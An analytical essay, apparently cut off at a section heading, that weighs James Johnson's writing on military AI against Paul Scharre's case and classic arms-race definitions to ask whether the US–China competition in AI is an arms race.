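# Is There an AI Arms Race? James Johnson's Work on Military AI and the Evidence For and Against

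## James Johnson's work and the question it raises

James Johnson is a scholar of strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen who writes about artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear weapons and the rivalry between the United States and China. Much of his work concerns military AI, which is machine-learning and related software that armed forces use for weapons, intelligence, planning, cyber operations or command. Politicians, officers and journalists often call the competition to develop it an arms race, a phrase Johnson has both used and warned against.

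In *Artificial Intelligence & Future Warfare*, an article in the journal Defense & Security Analysis, Johnson (2019) concluded that the rapid spread of AI "could generate a destabilizing and potentially intractable AI arms race". In *The US, Indo-Pacific, AI and Emerging Security Technologies*, a 2022 chapter in a Routledge handbook, he wrote that accelerating competition in research, adoption and deployment "does not necessarily mean an 'arms race' is taking place". He added that framing the rivalry as an arms race could push militaries towards doctrines that make arms racing and war more likely. Yet four pages later he referred to "this emergent arms race", and in the conclusion he referred to an "innovation arms race".

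Read literally, the 2019 and 2022 statements are compatible. In 2019 Johnson made a forecast, hedged with "could" and "potentially", and in 2022 he cautioned that speed alone does not prove a race. The difficulty is that in the 2022 chapter he advises against a label and then applies it. He does not define an arms race (roughly, rivals building up military power unusually fast, each in response to the other) in either text, so a reader cannot check either use of the term. The word "innovation" makes his meaning even less clear. Johnson had already suggested in 2019 that competitors in AI would care less about a lead in warheads than about a lead in information, which they need to train their algorithms.

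### Career and main works

Johnson spent 20 years in finance before becoming an academic, according to *OE in high places*, a profile by his former school, Queen Elizabeth's School, Barnet. He spent much of that time in China and speaks fluent Mandarin, according to a summary of one of his talks by NSI (2023), an American analysis firm. He took a doctorate at Leicester and held posts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California and at Dublin City University. The University of Aberdeen now lists him as Senior Lecturer and Director of Strategic Studies. It also lists a visiting post at Harvard's Belfer Center and advisory work for the US Department of Defense, NATO's Nuclear Planning Group and the UK Ministry of Defence.

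His first book, from 2018, was about military relations between the United States and China under President Obama. It included a chapter on the security dilemma, a situation in which what one state does to be safer makes another less safe, so that the other responds. AI entered his writing as a new irritant in a rivalry he already knew well. His main works on it, in order:

- 2019: *Artificial Intelligence & Future Warfare*, on drones, cyber operations and Chinese military thinking, with the arms race warning in its conclusion.
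- 2019: *The End of Military-Techno Pax Americana?*, in The Pacific Review, on why Washington sees Chinese progress in AI as a military threat.
- 2020: *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, in The Washington Quarterly, on how machine speed, bias and vulnerability to hacking could upset nuclear stability.
- 2020: *Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability*, in Strategic Studies Quarterly, on the danger that AI-enhanced conventional weapons pose to nuclear forces.
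- 2021: *Artificial intelligence and the future of warfare*, a Manchester University Press book that takes up the themes of the articles at length.
- 2022: the Routledge chapter on the Indo-Pacific.
- 2023: *AI and the Bomb*, from Oxford University Press, which the University of Aberdeen describes as drawing on political psychology and neuroscience as well as strategic studies.
- 2024: *The AI Commander*, also from Oxford, on the ethics and psychology of sharing command with machines.
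- 2024: *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, in the Review of International Studies, against the belief that a nuclear stalemate keeps small conflicts small.
- 2025: *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, a policy note for a commission on military AI that the Dutch government set up.
- 2026: *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, in International Affairs, on software that advises commanders and so takes part in their decisions.
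- 2026: *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, in the European Journal of International Security, on leaders who mistake machine-generated scenarios for knowledge of an enemy's intentions.
- 2026: *Foxes and Hedgehogs in Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, in Defence Studies, on how flexible and doctrinaire leaders would treat the same machine advice.
- Forthcoming: *Machines at the Brink*, from Oxford, on AI advice in nuclear crises.

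In 2019 Johnson wrote a good deal about states competing to acquire AI. More recently he has written mostly about what could happen in command posts during a crisis once states have it. He makes the arms race claim mainly in the earlier work, which predates the generative systems he now studies.

### Military AI as an enabler

In 2019, Johnson defined AI broadly as computer systems that perform tasks requiring human intelligence, such as visual perception, speech recognition and decision-making. Three of the military uses he describes illustrate the range.

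Project Maven began as a Pentagon team under Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary. It was set up to examine how AI could support counter-terrorism operations in Syria and help find hidden mobile missile launchers. The Harop is an Israeli loitering munition, in effect a drone that serves as its own warhead. It can stay in the air for up to six hours, and when it detects an enemy radar it dives onto the signal without human direction. The remaining example is cyber defence. Conventional tools look for code that matches known malicious code, so an attacker can evade them by altering small portions of it. Newer tools flag unusual changes in how a network behaves, which gives them a better chance against an attack nobody has seen before.

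The Harop is a slightly odd example to include with the others. By Johnson's own account, loitering munitions follow pre-programmed targeting criteria, and that is closer to older automation than to machine learning. If such weapons count as military AI, then military AI is more widespread and appeared earlier than if only software that learns counts.

Johnson calls AI an enabler and a force multiplier, meaning that it makes a state's existing forces more effective. He considers it "more akin to electricity, radios, radar" than to a weapon. His example is the drone swarm. One cheap drone is unlikely to threaten an F-35 stealth fighter, but hundreds attacking together under the control of AI might overwhelm it.

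Others share this view. A 2018 commentary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had already likened AI to electricity and the combustion engine, and *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI* (Black, 2025) added the semiconductor and the internet. In his 2020 Washington Quarterly article, Johnson concluded from this view that AI alone is unlikely to be a strategic game-changer. He expected it to reinforce the destabilising effects of advanced conventional weapons, above all those that can threaten an opponent's nuclear forces. The view also implies that an AI arms race would be hard to observe. Cold War analysts could count missiles, but an enabling technology is built into drones, radars and planning software, often under other budget headings.

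Much of the technology is also dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. Johnson points out that a drone built to deliver parcels has much the same specifications as one that delivers explosives, and that software trained to recognise cats on YouTube could also help a military drone spot people on the ground. Armed forces and companies compete for the same engineers and run similar hardware. Dual-use technology tends to spread faster than technology such as stealth, which is expensive and has no civilian market. It is also harder for a rival to interpret. In *The End of Military-Techno Pax Americana?*, Johnson predicted that Washington would see even incremental Chinese progress in AI through a military lens. If so, a commercial advance in one country could set off a military response in the other even if nobody had built a weapon.

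### Deterrence and strategic stability

Deterrence means keeping opponents from acting by making them expect to lose more than they would gain. Between nuclear powers, it depends on a potential attacker believing that enough of the victim's weapons would survive to strike back. Because deterrence depends on the opponent's judgement, Johnson said in the talk that NSI summarised that it requires understanding the other side's interests, priorities, objectives and perceptions. The summary expresses doubt that AI will ever understand these things.

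Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little reason to strike first (crisis stability) or to build up their forces (arms race stability). Johnson acknowledged in 2020 that the term has no universally accepted definition. His own working definition, the absence of incentives for any country to launch a nuclear first strike, covers only crisis stability.

That choice matters for the arms race question, because AI could damage crisis stability even without an arms race. The 2025 policy note describes an invented conflict, the "2030 Flash War", which begins when a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese autonomous vessel. China's AI-enabled command system classifies the collision as a deliberate provocation and recommends countermeasures. Taiwan's systems classify those countermeasures as aggression and trigger the deployment of missile batteries. Within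 48 hours, the conflict escalates to a limited nuclear exchange. The danger in this scenario comes from the speed of systems both sides already own, and neither side is building up forces in response to the other. Johnson presents the scenario as a way to explore possible paths to war, and it isn't evidence that events would go this way. But it does show that much of his case for worry would still hold if "arms race" turned out to be the wrong term.

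### Four questions in one

People who ask whether the AI arms race is "real or hype" are usually asking several things at once, and the answers can differ.

Even people who reject the term "arms race" accept that the rivals are competing in AI. China's government published a plan in 2017 to reach a world-leading position in AI by 2030. The Pentagon's first AI strategy cited Chinese and Russian investment as a reason for the United States to adopt military AI. Johnson quotes Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, a former head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who called the situation strategic competition and "not an arms race". Shanahan also said he did not want a future in which potential adversaries had a fully AI-enabled force and the United States did not.

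Whether the competition amounts to an arms race depends on how fast each side is building up and why. In *The Challenges of AI Command and Control*, a 2023 commentary for the European Leadership Network, Johnson called the drive to combine AI with military capabilities "irreversible and exponential". Speed alone would not settle the question, since a state might adopt AI quickly to save on staff, or because commercial suppliers offer it cheaply, regardless of what its rivals did.

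Johnson is more sceptical about the technology than his 2019 warning might suggest. He opened the Washington Quarterly article with the gap between what people expect of AI and what it can do militarily, citing an algorithm that mistook a baby holding a toothbrush for a baby with a baseball bat. The example dates from 2016 and image recognition has improved greatly since, so it is weak evidence about present systems. The 2019 article has a more durable point, quoted from Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They argued that AI for hunting mobile missiles may be destabilising because "it works just well enough to feed uncertainty". Because states respond to what they fear a rival can do, an arms race could develop over a disappointing technology. It is also possible for a technology to work very well and spread without an arms race.

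Finally, talk of an arms race may persuade officials that they are in one. They may then hurry systems into service, and their rivals may take the haste as a reason to do the same. Johnson drew on a 2019 paper by Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of autonomous weapons, when he cautioned about this framing in 2022. He had contributed to such talk himself with two pieces for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public: "China and the US are Racing to Develop AI Weapons" and "Is the US Losing the Artificial Intelligence Arms Race?" Editors often choose headlines, so these are weak evidence of what he believed, but they are fair examples of the language he later cautioned against.

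## What counts as an arms race

Johnson did not define "arms race", so people who argue about whether AI fits the term have to borrow a definition. The most relevant one here comes from Michael Wallace's 1979 article "Arms Races and Escalation", in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, applied it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argued that states are competing over military AI but that their competition does not meet Wallace's definition.

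### Wallace's conditions

For Wallace, an arms race exists only when all of the following hold:

- Military spending grows abnormally fast. Normal growth is 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In a race it exceeds 10%, and it can reach 20 to 25%.
- At least two states build up in this way at the same time.
- The military competition causes the growth. Spending that rises for domestic reasons, such as keeping shipyards open, doesn't count.
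- The states' foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.
- The states have roughly comparable capabilities.

Wallace turned the first two conditions into an index by multiplying the two sides' growth rates, so it was high only if both were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed such a build-up, 23 escalated to war, compared with 3 of the 71 other disputes. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, records that critics attacked both the index and Wallace's selection of disputes. Scharre acknowledges that other scholars use a different growth threshold or none, so the 10% threshold is best read as a convention.

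The condition about causes is the hardest to check, since budgets do not show why governments spend the money. In a 1971 article excerpted in Perlego's *The Arms Race*, the strategist Colin Gray wrote that it is extremely difficult in practice to separate decisions aimed at a rival from decisions taken for domestic reasons. Gray thought both kinds mattered to an arms race, because a rival can rarely risk ignoring a build-up that looks domestically motivated. Wallace's wording excludes a build-up that began for domestic reasons, even if it frightens neighbouring states.

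### Definitions without a growth threshold

In *Arms Races*, Huntington (1958) defined an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions with conflicting purposes or mutual fears. The increase can be quantitative, meaning more of the same weapons, or qualitative, meaning new weapons that replace the old. Huntington set no minimum rate of growth and counted 13 such races from 1840 onwards.

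The two definitions give different answers for the British and German navies before the First World War. In 1905 Britain began building HMS Dreadnought, an all-big-gun battleship that made every older battleship much less valuable, including Britain's own. Germany took the chance to compete in a new class of ship where Britain had no great lead. By 1908 Britain had authorised twelve Dreadnoughts and Germany nine. Yet British naval spending had fallen from about £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09. Huntington counted this as an arms race. An analyst who looked for British spending growth above 10% in those years would have missed it, although Scharre calls the same rivalry a classic arms race.

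Huntington thought such cases were normal. In a quantitative race a state must decide how much to take from civilian uses, while in a qualitative race it must decide how soon to replace old weapons with new ones. In the second case the state moves money within its military budget, and the total rises significantly only if it tries to keep both old and new forces. The same thing had happened half a century earlier with ironclads, the first armoured warships. In May 1861 France had fifteen built or under construction and Britain had seven. Britain had overtaken France by 1866, yet its naval spending fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867.

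In another respect Huntington's definition is narrower than Wallace's, because it allows only two sides. Huntington dismissed a "general" arms race among many powers as a fallacy, so a competition among the United States, China and Russia would have to be broken down into pairs.

Barry Buzan, a scholar of international relations, proposed a scale, according to a book by Andrew Tan that Perlego also excerpts. The ordinary upkeep of military strength is at one end, arms racing, a term reserved for the most extreme cases, is at the other, and a grey area lies between them. Buzan also warned that the two are harder to tell apart when technology moves quickly, because states in an insecure world keep modernising for fear of missing an advance, and this routine upkeep can then look very much like a race. On Buzan's scale, the Dreadnought years might fall anywhere from the grey area to the arms-racing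 end, depending on the relative weight given to ships and money.

Scholars dispute whether even the best-known case, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, was an arms race. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, called the concept "mainly metaphor". Gray saw action and reaction at the broadest level, where large shifts in American defence budgets eventually affected Soviet ones, and at the finest, where Soviet forces adapted their tactics to particular American weapons. The pattern tended to disappear in major weapons programmes. Yet Gray insisted in the same paper that there was an arms race, in which the Soviet Union ran and the United States jogged.

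Costlow, Peters and Balzer (2023), in *A Misleading Metaphor*, go further. They cite three Cold War studies, two of them highly classified at the time, that found only slow, loose links between the US and Soviet arsenals. They also report that Gray eventually gave up trying to define "arms race" in a useful way. Both works argue against people who warned that new American weapons would provoke a response, which is a reason for some caution about their conclusions. Even so, a definition that required a prompt reaction to each enemy programme would probably exclude the US–Soviet competition, which few people would accept. The condition about causes therefore has to allow for slow and clumsy reactions.

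### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist best known for his mathematics of weather, began describing the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His arms race model treats action and reaction as a pair of equations, in which x and y are the arms levels of two countries and x′ and y′ are the rates at which those levels change:

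x′ = ay − mx + g

y′ = bx − ny + h

The term ay is the first country's reaction to the second's arms, and bx is the second's reaction to the first's. A larger a or b means a stronger reaction. The terms mx and ny are what Richardson called fatigue, the degree to which a country's existing arms slow its further arming, for example through their cost. The constants g and h stand for grievance, which would lead each country to arm even if the other had no weapons.

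Suppose that g and h are both 10 and that m and n are both 0.4. If neither country reacted to the other, each would settle at 25, where fatigue of 0.4 × 25 cancels the grievance of 10. Now let a and b be 0.3. When both countries have reached 100, each one's rival's arms add 30 and its grievance adds 10, while fatigue subtracts 40, so both stay at 100. If a and b are 0.5 instead, the additions at that level are 50 and 10 and fatigue still subtracts 40, so both keep building, and they add more each year. In general, the build-up settles if mn is greater than ab and grows without limit if ab is greater than mn. Here mn is 0.16, while ab is 0.09 when a and b are 0.3 and 0.25 when they are 0.5.

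Starting from zero, and counting time in years, the two cases develop as follows:

| Year | Arms of each country, a = b = 0.3 | Arms of each country, a = b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63 | 172 |
| 20 | 86 | 639 |
| 30 | 95 | 1,909 |

The example also shows a weakness in growth thresholds. Let x and y stand for military spending, as they did when Richardson tested the model on the years 1908 to 1914. In both columns, spending grows by more than 10% a year for the first seven years. Someone measuring growth during that time could not tell which build-up was about to level off.

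Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains why the equations have been hard to test. Richardson did not fix what x and y measure or over what period the countries react, so a researcher can adjust these choices until the results confirm a prior belief. Most surveys find limited statistical support for stable equations of this kind. The equations fitted India and Pakistan better than most cases from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries went nuclear. In the model, each pair among three countries can be stable while the three together are not, which is a reason to doubt Huntington's view that a many-sided race is only a sum of two-sided ones.

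Smith's most useful warning for the AI debate is that different causes can produce the same pattern of spending growth. Two countries may each increase spending exponentially because of their own arms industries, without reacting to each other, or because both fear a third country. Fast, simultaneous growth would therefore satisfy Wallace's first two conditions but would not show whether the condition about causes is met. Richardson made modest claims for the equations, which he said described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

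### Three other kinds of competition

Scharre prefers to call the competition in military AI a security dilemma. The idea that one state's safety can come at another's expense goes back to the political scientist John Herz, and Robert Jervis gave it its standard formulation in 1978. Charles Glaser, another political scientist, pointed out that making a rival less secure is not obviously bad, because it can deter the rival from attacking. It becomes a problem when the rival responds and the first state ends up no safer than before, or worse off.

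A security dilemma can arise at any rate of spending, because a state can alarm its neighbour by moving or automating the forces it already has. Some arms races also have causes other than a security dilemma. In Huntington's account, the German and Japanese governments that began rearming in the 1930s were unwilling to accept the existing balance of power, so reassurance about their safety would hardly have stopped them. Glaser also argued that joining a race is sometimes sensible. The encyclopedia article *Arms race* lists three such circumstances: when attack is easier than defence, when a declining state faces a rising one, and when new technology makes the leading power's weapons obsolete. AI enthusiasts expect something close to the last of these. If they are right, an AI arms race would not necessarily mean that anyone was behaving foolishly.

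States can also race for a technology whose main rewards are civilian. Scharre accepts that this may well be happening with AI and compares it to industrialisation. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, and rose by 7% in Russia. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land surface. A technology race can therefore shift military power on a huge scale. It still differs from an arms race, because states are not competing specifically for weapons and one country's gains, such as better medicine in China, need not make another country less safe.

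Biologists use "arms race" in a different sense. In a 1979 paper that Smith discusses, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described how foxes evolve to catch rabbits while rabbits evolve to escape, with each improvement in one lineage creating pressure for a counter-improvement in the other. No budget is involved, and neither species necessarily gains an advantage over the other. Dawkins and Krebs were more exact than Richardson about who is racing (lineages, not individual animals) and over what period. Scharre uses this sense for one part of his argument.

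### Scharre's case against the label

Scharre quotes Heather Roff's earlier objection to the "arms race" label and, like Johnson, starts from the view that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. That alone does not settle much, because states can race to build weapons that depend on a general-purpose technology. For example, the battleship Dreadnought ran on steam turbines, which were also used in power stations.

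Scharre then applies Wallace's conditions. The United States and China arguably qualify as comparable rivals whose policies depend on each other, but he says they fail the condition on spending. Bloomberg Government, a research service, identified $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the American defence budget for 2020, roughly 0.7% of a total above $700 billion. Scharre grants that such estimates are crude but considers the sum far too small for an arms race. Private companies spend much more, but he thinks adding their money would weaken the case for calling it an *arms* race, since most of it does not go into weapons.

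Scharre still sees dangers in the competition. One is that it changes warfare in a way that leaves every participant worse off, as he thinks poison gas did in the First World War. Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary, once asked how the United States would respond if rivals handed decisions to machines that were faster than humans, even if the decisions were bad. Each military might automate more just to keep pace, until events on the battlefield moved too quickly for people to control or stop. Scharre calls this possibility an "arms race in speed", in the biologists' sense of the term, and compares it to the "flash crashes" that high-speed trading has helped to cause in financial markets. Regulators can halt trading in those markets, but no equivalent authority exists in war.

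The other danger is a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which militaries field unreliable systems because they fear that a rival will field them first. Scharre's most detailed evidence is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000. The case shows that a military will skip tests under pressure, but not that fear of a rival will make it do so. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, and Scharre mentions no foreign competitor. If an ordinary deadline can have this effect, a belief that China is ahead might well have it too.

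Scharre concludes that governments should invest in testing, reassure one another about it, and stop talking about an AI arms race, because such talk encourages shortcuts. He still uses the phrase to describe competition in speed, a sense he considers accurate, while warning officials against the sense he considers false. He shares much of Johnson's worry, though a reader who remembers only the headline "There is no AI arms race" could easily miss this.

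In October 2025 Scharre restated the case to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. He called the situation "an adoption competition", put AI at about 1% of the Pentagon's budget, and said that such a share was "not even a priority", whatever senior officials claimed. He also argued that a lead in developing AI matters little. If American AI companies are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but the US military is five or even ten years behind the companies, the side that learns to use the technology faster will gain more than the side that invents it.

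Scharre attributed the 1% figure to work Bloomberg had done "a couple years ago", so it is not new evidence, and it may be the 2020 estimate rounded up. The American budgets for 2026 and 2027 are a better guide to the present.

### Can a spending threshold catch a race in software?

Wallace's condition concerns how fast military spending grows, but Scharre's figure of 0.7% is a share of one country's spending in one year. He gives no growth rate for the United States and no figure for China, so the 0.7% cannot show that the condition fails.

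A growth rate for the whole budget wouldn't help much either, because a government could pursue AI very rapidly for several years without coming near Wallace's 10% threshold. Suppose the Pentagon had doubled its spending on AI research in a single year, from $5 billion to $10 billion, and held everything else flat. Its total budget would have grown by 0.7%. For AI alone to push total growth to 10%, that spending would have had to rise fifteenfold in a year, to $75 billion.

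Applying the threshold only to AI spending creates the opposite problem, because spending on almost any new technology grows by more than 10% a year when it starts from a small base. That includes office software that militaries don't buy to compete with China.

The 0.7% figure is more informative under Huntington's definition, which Scharre does not use. If a qualitative race consists of replacing old forces with new ones, the share of the budget that has moved to the new forces is a natural measure of it. In 2020 very little had moved. Scharre made a similar point to Rodriguez when he said that the Pentagon's actual first priority, judging by its spending, was the F-35 fighter. By this measure, his scepticism about an arms race in 2020 was reasonable, but the case for it would weaken if money shifted from crewed aircraft and ships to autonomous systems, even if the total budget stayed the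 same.

However, the share is a less reliable measure for software than it was for battleships. Dreadnoughts were expensive and easy to count, but a targeting program can be cheap to copy once written, and its cost may appear under the drone or radar that runs it. The Bloomberg estimate also covers only research and development, so it leaves out whatever the Pentagon spent on buying and operating systems that contain AI. According to Scharre, the Pentagon itself had no good internal figure. Green's *Economics of the Arms Race*, a McGill Law Journal article written long before AI was an issue, defines an arms race by upward changes in the quantity or quality of weapons and personnel rather than by military spending, because spending figures miss changes in quality.

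Military software is also hard to compare, both for the states themselves and for the people studying them. Huntington thought an arms race required each government to have some information about the other's forces. Scharre told Rodriguez that planes, ships and tanks can be counted, but that it is very hard to know whether one side's swarming algorithm is better than the other's without fighting. Huntington's own cases suggest that a race in software is still possible, because states reacted to each other even when their information was poor. In 1909 Britain authorised four extra Dreadnoughts because it wrongly suspected that Germany was secretly exceeding its announced programme. In 1914 Germany believed the French army to be 121,000 men larger than its own, while France believed the German army to be larger by 134,000. With AI, each side could react mostly to its own estimate of the other,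 and a comparison of actual capabilities would not explain those reactions.

"Adoption competition" and "arms race" may also overlap more than Scharre suggests. Adoption concerns how soon a military puts new technology to use, which Huntington thought was the central question in a qualitative race. If the Pentagon hurries its adoption because China is hurrying, that could be an arms race under Huntington's definition but might not be under Wallace's. The disagreement is therefore partly about definitions and partly about whether each military would be adopting AI at the same pace if the other were not.

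### Private money

Scharre has good reason to leave private AI investment out of an arms race measured by military spending. Companies invest mainly to win customers, and Wallace excludes growth driven by domestic forces from his definition of an arms race. If every data centre counted as an armament, any large commercial boom in a country with rivals would count as an arms race.

But private development has not prevented arms races in the past. Huntington notes that before the First World War, private firms did most weapons development and sold to any interested state, which is why the great powers' armaments looked so alike. Unlike those firms, a company that trains a language model mostly sells products that aren't weapons. Even so, a military that buys a finished commercial product avoids much of the cost of developing it, so its budget understates how much capability it is gaining.

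Private investment also makes it harder to identify why militaries are adopting AI, and this point supports Scharre. When commercial AI improves quickly, both militaries have a reason to modernise whether or not they fear each other. Buzan called this pressure the technological imperative and thought it could make states behave as if they were racing. The US and Chinese armed forces could both adopt AI rapidly at the same time because suppliers in both countries had started offering something useful.

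A workable rule would be to count what armed forces acquire and use, whoever paid to develop it, and to count private investment only where a government funds or directs it because of a rival. Some cases would still be hard to classify because governments often defend support for chip factories and AI laboratories on both commercial and military grounds. Outsiders then face the problem Gray described in 1971 of telling decisions aimed at a rival from those made for domestic reasons.

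## Johnson's argument that the competition could become intractable

Johnson warned in 2019 that an AI arms race could be "intractable" as well as destabilising. He did not define that word either, and his reasons are scattered through the article. Put in order, they come to six premises:

1. AI makes existing weapons more powerful.
2. Companies develop much of the technology for civilian customers, so it spreads beyond any one state's control.
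3. Rivals cannot see how good each other's military AI is.
4. Each side reads the other's programme as hostile, whether or not it is.
5. The side with stricter rules on autonomous weapons comes under pressure to loosen them.
6. The same pressure leads armed forces to field systems before the technology is ready.

### Stronger weapons that spread easily

Johnson expected AI to give armed forces significant advantages in battle even if machines decide no better than people, because forces using it would sense, decide and manoeuvre faster. His strongest argument for an arms race concerns drone swarms. In *Artificial Intelligence & Future Warfare* he wrote that only systems of equivalent speed, autonomy and intelligence could defend against a deep attack by cheap autonomous drones. If so, a state whose rival acquires swarms must acquire similar systems.

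The best objection comes from Johnson's observation in the same article that new technology, with the possible exception of nuclear weapons, rarely shifts the military balance by itself, and that how armed forces use it usually matters more. Burdette and colleagues at RAND (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, likewise advised the US military to look for uses of AI that exploit mass, deception, cyber resilience and the freedom of junior commanders to act. A state therefore cannot infer from a rival's purchases how much stronger the rival has become.

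It is also unclear whether AI favours attack or defence. Johnson expected it to help both in cyberspace. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found "little clarity" about how AI would change security. If AI mainly strengthened defence, one state could make itself safer without endangering the other, and the case for an arms race would be much weaker.

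Johnson contrasted the spread of autonomous weapons with that of nuclear weapons, which require expensive and heavily regulated materials. He cited an estimate that world spending on unmanned military vehicles tripled between 2000 and 2015, and he noted that Islamic State had flown drones in Iraq and Syria. Language models have since become a better example. In *Artificial Eyes*, the security company Recorded Future judged it very likely that China's military and defence industry had adapted both foreign and domestic models for intelligence work.

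However, Johnson acknowledged in a footnote that processors, the complexity of deep learning and a lack of know-how would all slow the spread. Governments have some control over processors. In 2017, for example, President Trump blocked a Chinese firm from buying Lattice Semiconductor, whose chips Johnson called critical to AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied 58 articles that Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics wrote between 2016 and 2020, and listed a shortage of high-end processors among the Chinese military's main obstacles. Johnson's premise therefore fits cheap drones and downloadable models better than it fits the hardware needed to train the largest systems.

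### Rivals who misjudge each other

The same CSET study contains good evidence that rivals misjudge each other's military AI. The Chinese writers tended to overestimate American capabilities, and some relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of US investment. CSET compared their fears to the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States.

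However, both countries publish a great deal. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military issued openly in 2023 and 2024, which show what it wanted to buy but not how well the products work. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, reviewed more than 100 Chinese articles from 2024 and 2025. It found many accounts of units using AI in logistics, but only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of machines. The Chinese military may not have had such systems, or it may have kept them secret. Rivals can therefore learn a fair amount about each other's priorities, but much less about how well their systems perform.

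Johnson predicted that China's pursuit of AI would feed a perception in Washington, "accurate or otherwise", that Beijing meant to use the technology for revisionist ends. He did not add this qualification when he wrote that Beijing's assessment of American programmes had heavily influenced its early approach to AI. One of these programmes was the Third Offset Strategy, which the Pentagon announced in 2014 to preserve its military lead through new technology.

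*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022, supports him on this point. Chinese defence writers showed minimal interest in military AI until 2015, the year after the Pentagon's announcement. They then mentioned the United States more often than all the other countries the study counted put together. An engineer at a state-owned electronics group wrote that the world's military powers were trying to widen their lead and that China "urgently needs to catch up".

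But interest also surged after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a leading human player at the board game Go in 2016. AlphaGo was a civilian project, yet the most cited of the 140 articles is about its military potential. Many of the writers admired American plans and wanted to copy them. A military that copies the leading power's methods because they look effective may buy much the same things as one that fears an attack. The study is good evidence that American programmes shaped Chinese thinking, but weaker evidence that fear was the main reason.

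A hostile reading of the other side's intentions may also be correct. CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), Greg Allen's account of four trips to China in 2018, quotes a Chinese major general who described his country's goal as narrowing the gap with "global advanced powers". If each side is preparing to fight the other, better information would not reassure either.

### Do Chinese military writers ignore the risks?

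Johnson's premise about unequal restraint depends on a contrast between the two countries. He wrote that China and Russia had "relatively few moral, legal or ethical qualms" about lethal autonomous weapons, and that discussion of the limits and risks of AI, autonomy and cyberwarfare "appears mostly absent from Chinese open-sources". He feared the United States might respond by giving up its commitment to keep humans in charge.

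He offered little support for this contrast. He cited an article on Russian robots for the claim about qualms and a chapter of his own 2018 book for the claim about Chinese sources. He also conceded that evidence on Chinese views was scarce and that the effect of Chinese command culture was uncertain. Leaders who distrust their officers might prefer machines, or they might refuse to give machines an authority they deny to people.

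Some contrary evidence already existed. In 2018, Allen heard Chinese diplomats and military scholars worry that AI would make misperception and unintended escalation more likely. That September, an influential Chinese government think tank called on the government to avoid AI arms races between countries.

Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, later took up the question directly. He told Lawfare that people in government and the private sector kept assuring him that China cared less about AI risks, and that he was "never quite satisfied" with their reasons. He therefore read the Chinese literature himself, and published the results as *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). His findings and those of the other three reviews differ:

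| Review | Articles | Period | What the Chinese writers said about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 58 | 2016–2020 | AI could cause miscalculation and escalation and weaken the ability to retaliate |
| Bresnick | 59 | 2020–2022 | Untrustworthy AI could start or escalate wars and kill civilians or friendly troops |
| *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* | 140 | 1988–2022 | Caution was rare, and most writers urged China to hurry |
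| Wang and colleagues | more than 100 | 2024–2025 | Much on hacking, poor data and machine error, little on escalation or loss of control |

Differences in how sources were selected explain part of the disagreement. Bresnick started with 130 papers and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI, so his sample was bound to contain doubts. Some of those doubts were about problems such as poor sensors, which have little to do with restraint, and only 20 of the 59 papers came from authors with military affiliations. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* selected articles with "intelligent" and "military" in their titles, which probably favoured enthusiasts.

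The RAND review comes closest to supporting Johnson. The military writers whom Wang and colleagues read worried about failures that would hurt their own side, such as hidden backdoors, false outputs and "information cocoons", in which officers see only what the software selects for them. They wrote little about dangers that both sides would share. One exception was a group at China's National University of Defense Technology, who warned that autonomous weapons might start an arms race, though their example was a "hegemonic country" that would find it easier to intervene abroad. The RAND researchers could not determine whether the reason for this neglect was indifference, secrecy or a belief that civilians should handle such questions.

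Johnson's "mostly absent" is therefore wrong as a general statement. He could defend the narrower claim that recent Chinese military journals contain little about escalation or loss of control. But what people write may not reflect how their government acts. Allen noted that China was pursuing military AI aggressively while its officials deplored arms races. In 2018 China also backed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, under a definition so narrow that Allen thought the ban would be useless.

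The premise could hold even if the contrast is false, because American officials who believe that China is careless might loosen their own rules regardless of what Chinese experts write in their journals. Whether US rules have actually loosened is a separate question.

### Weapons fielded too early

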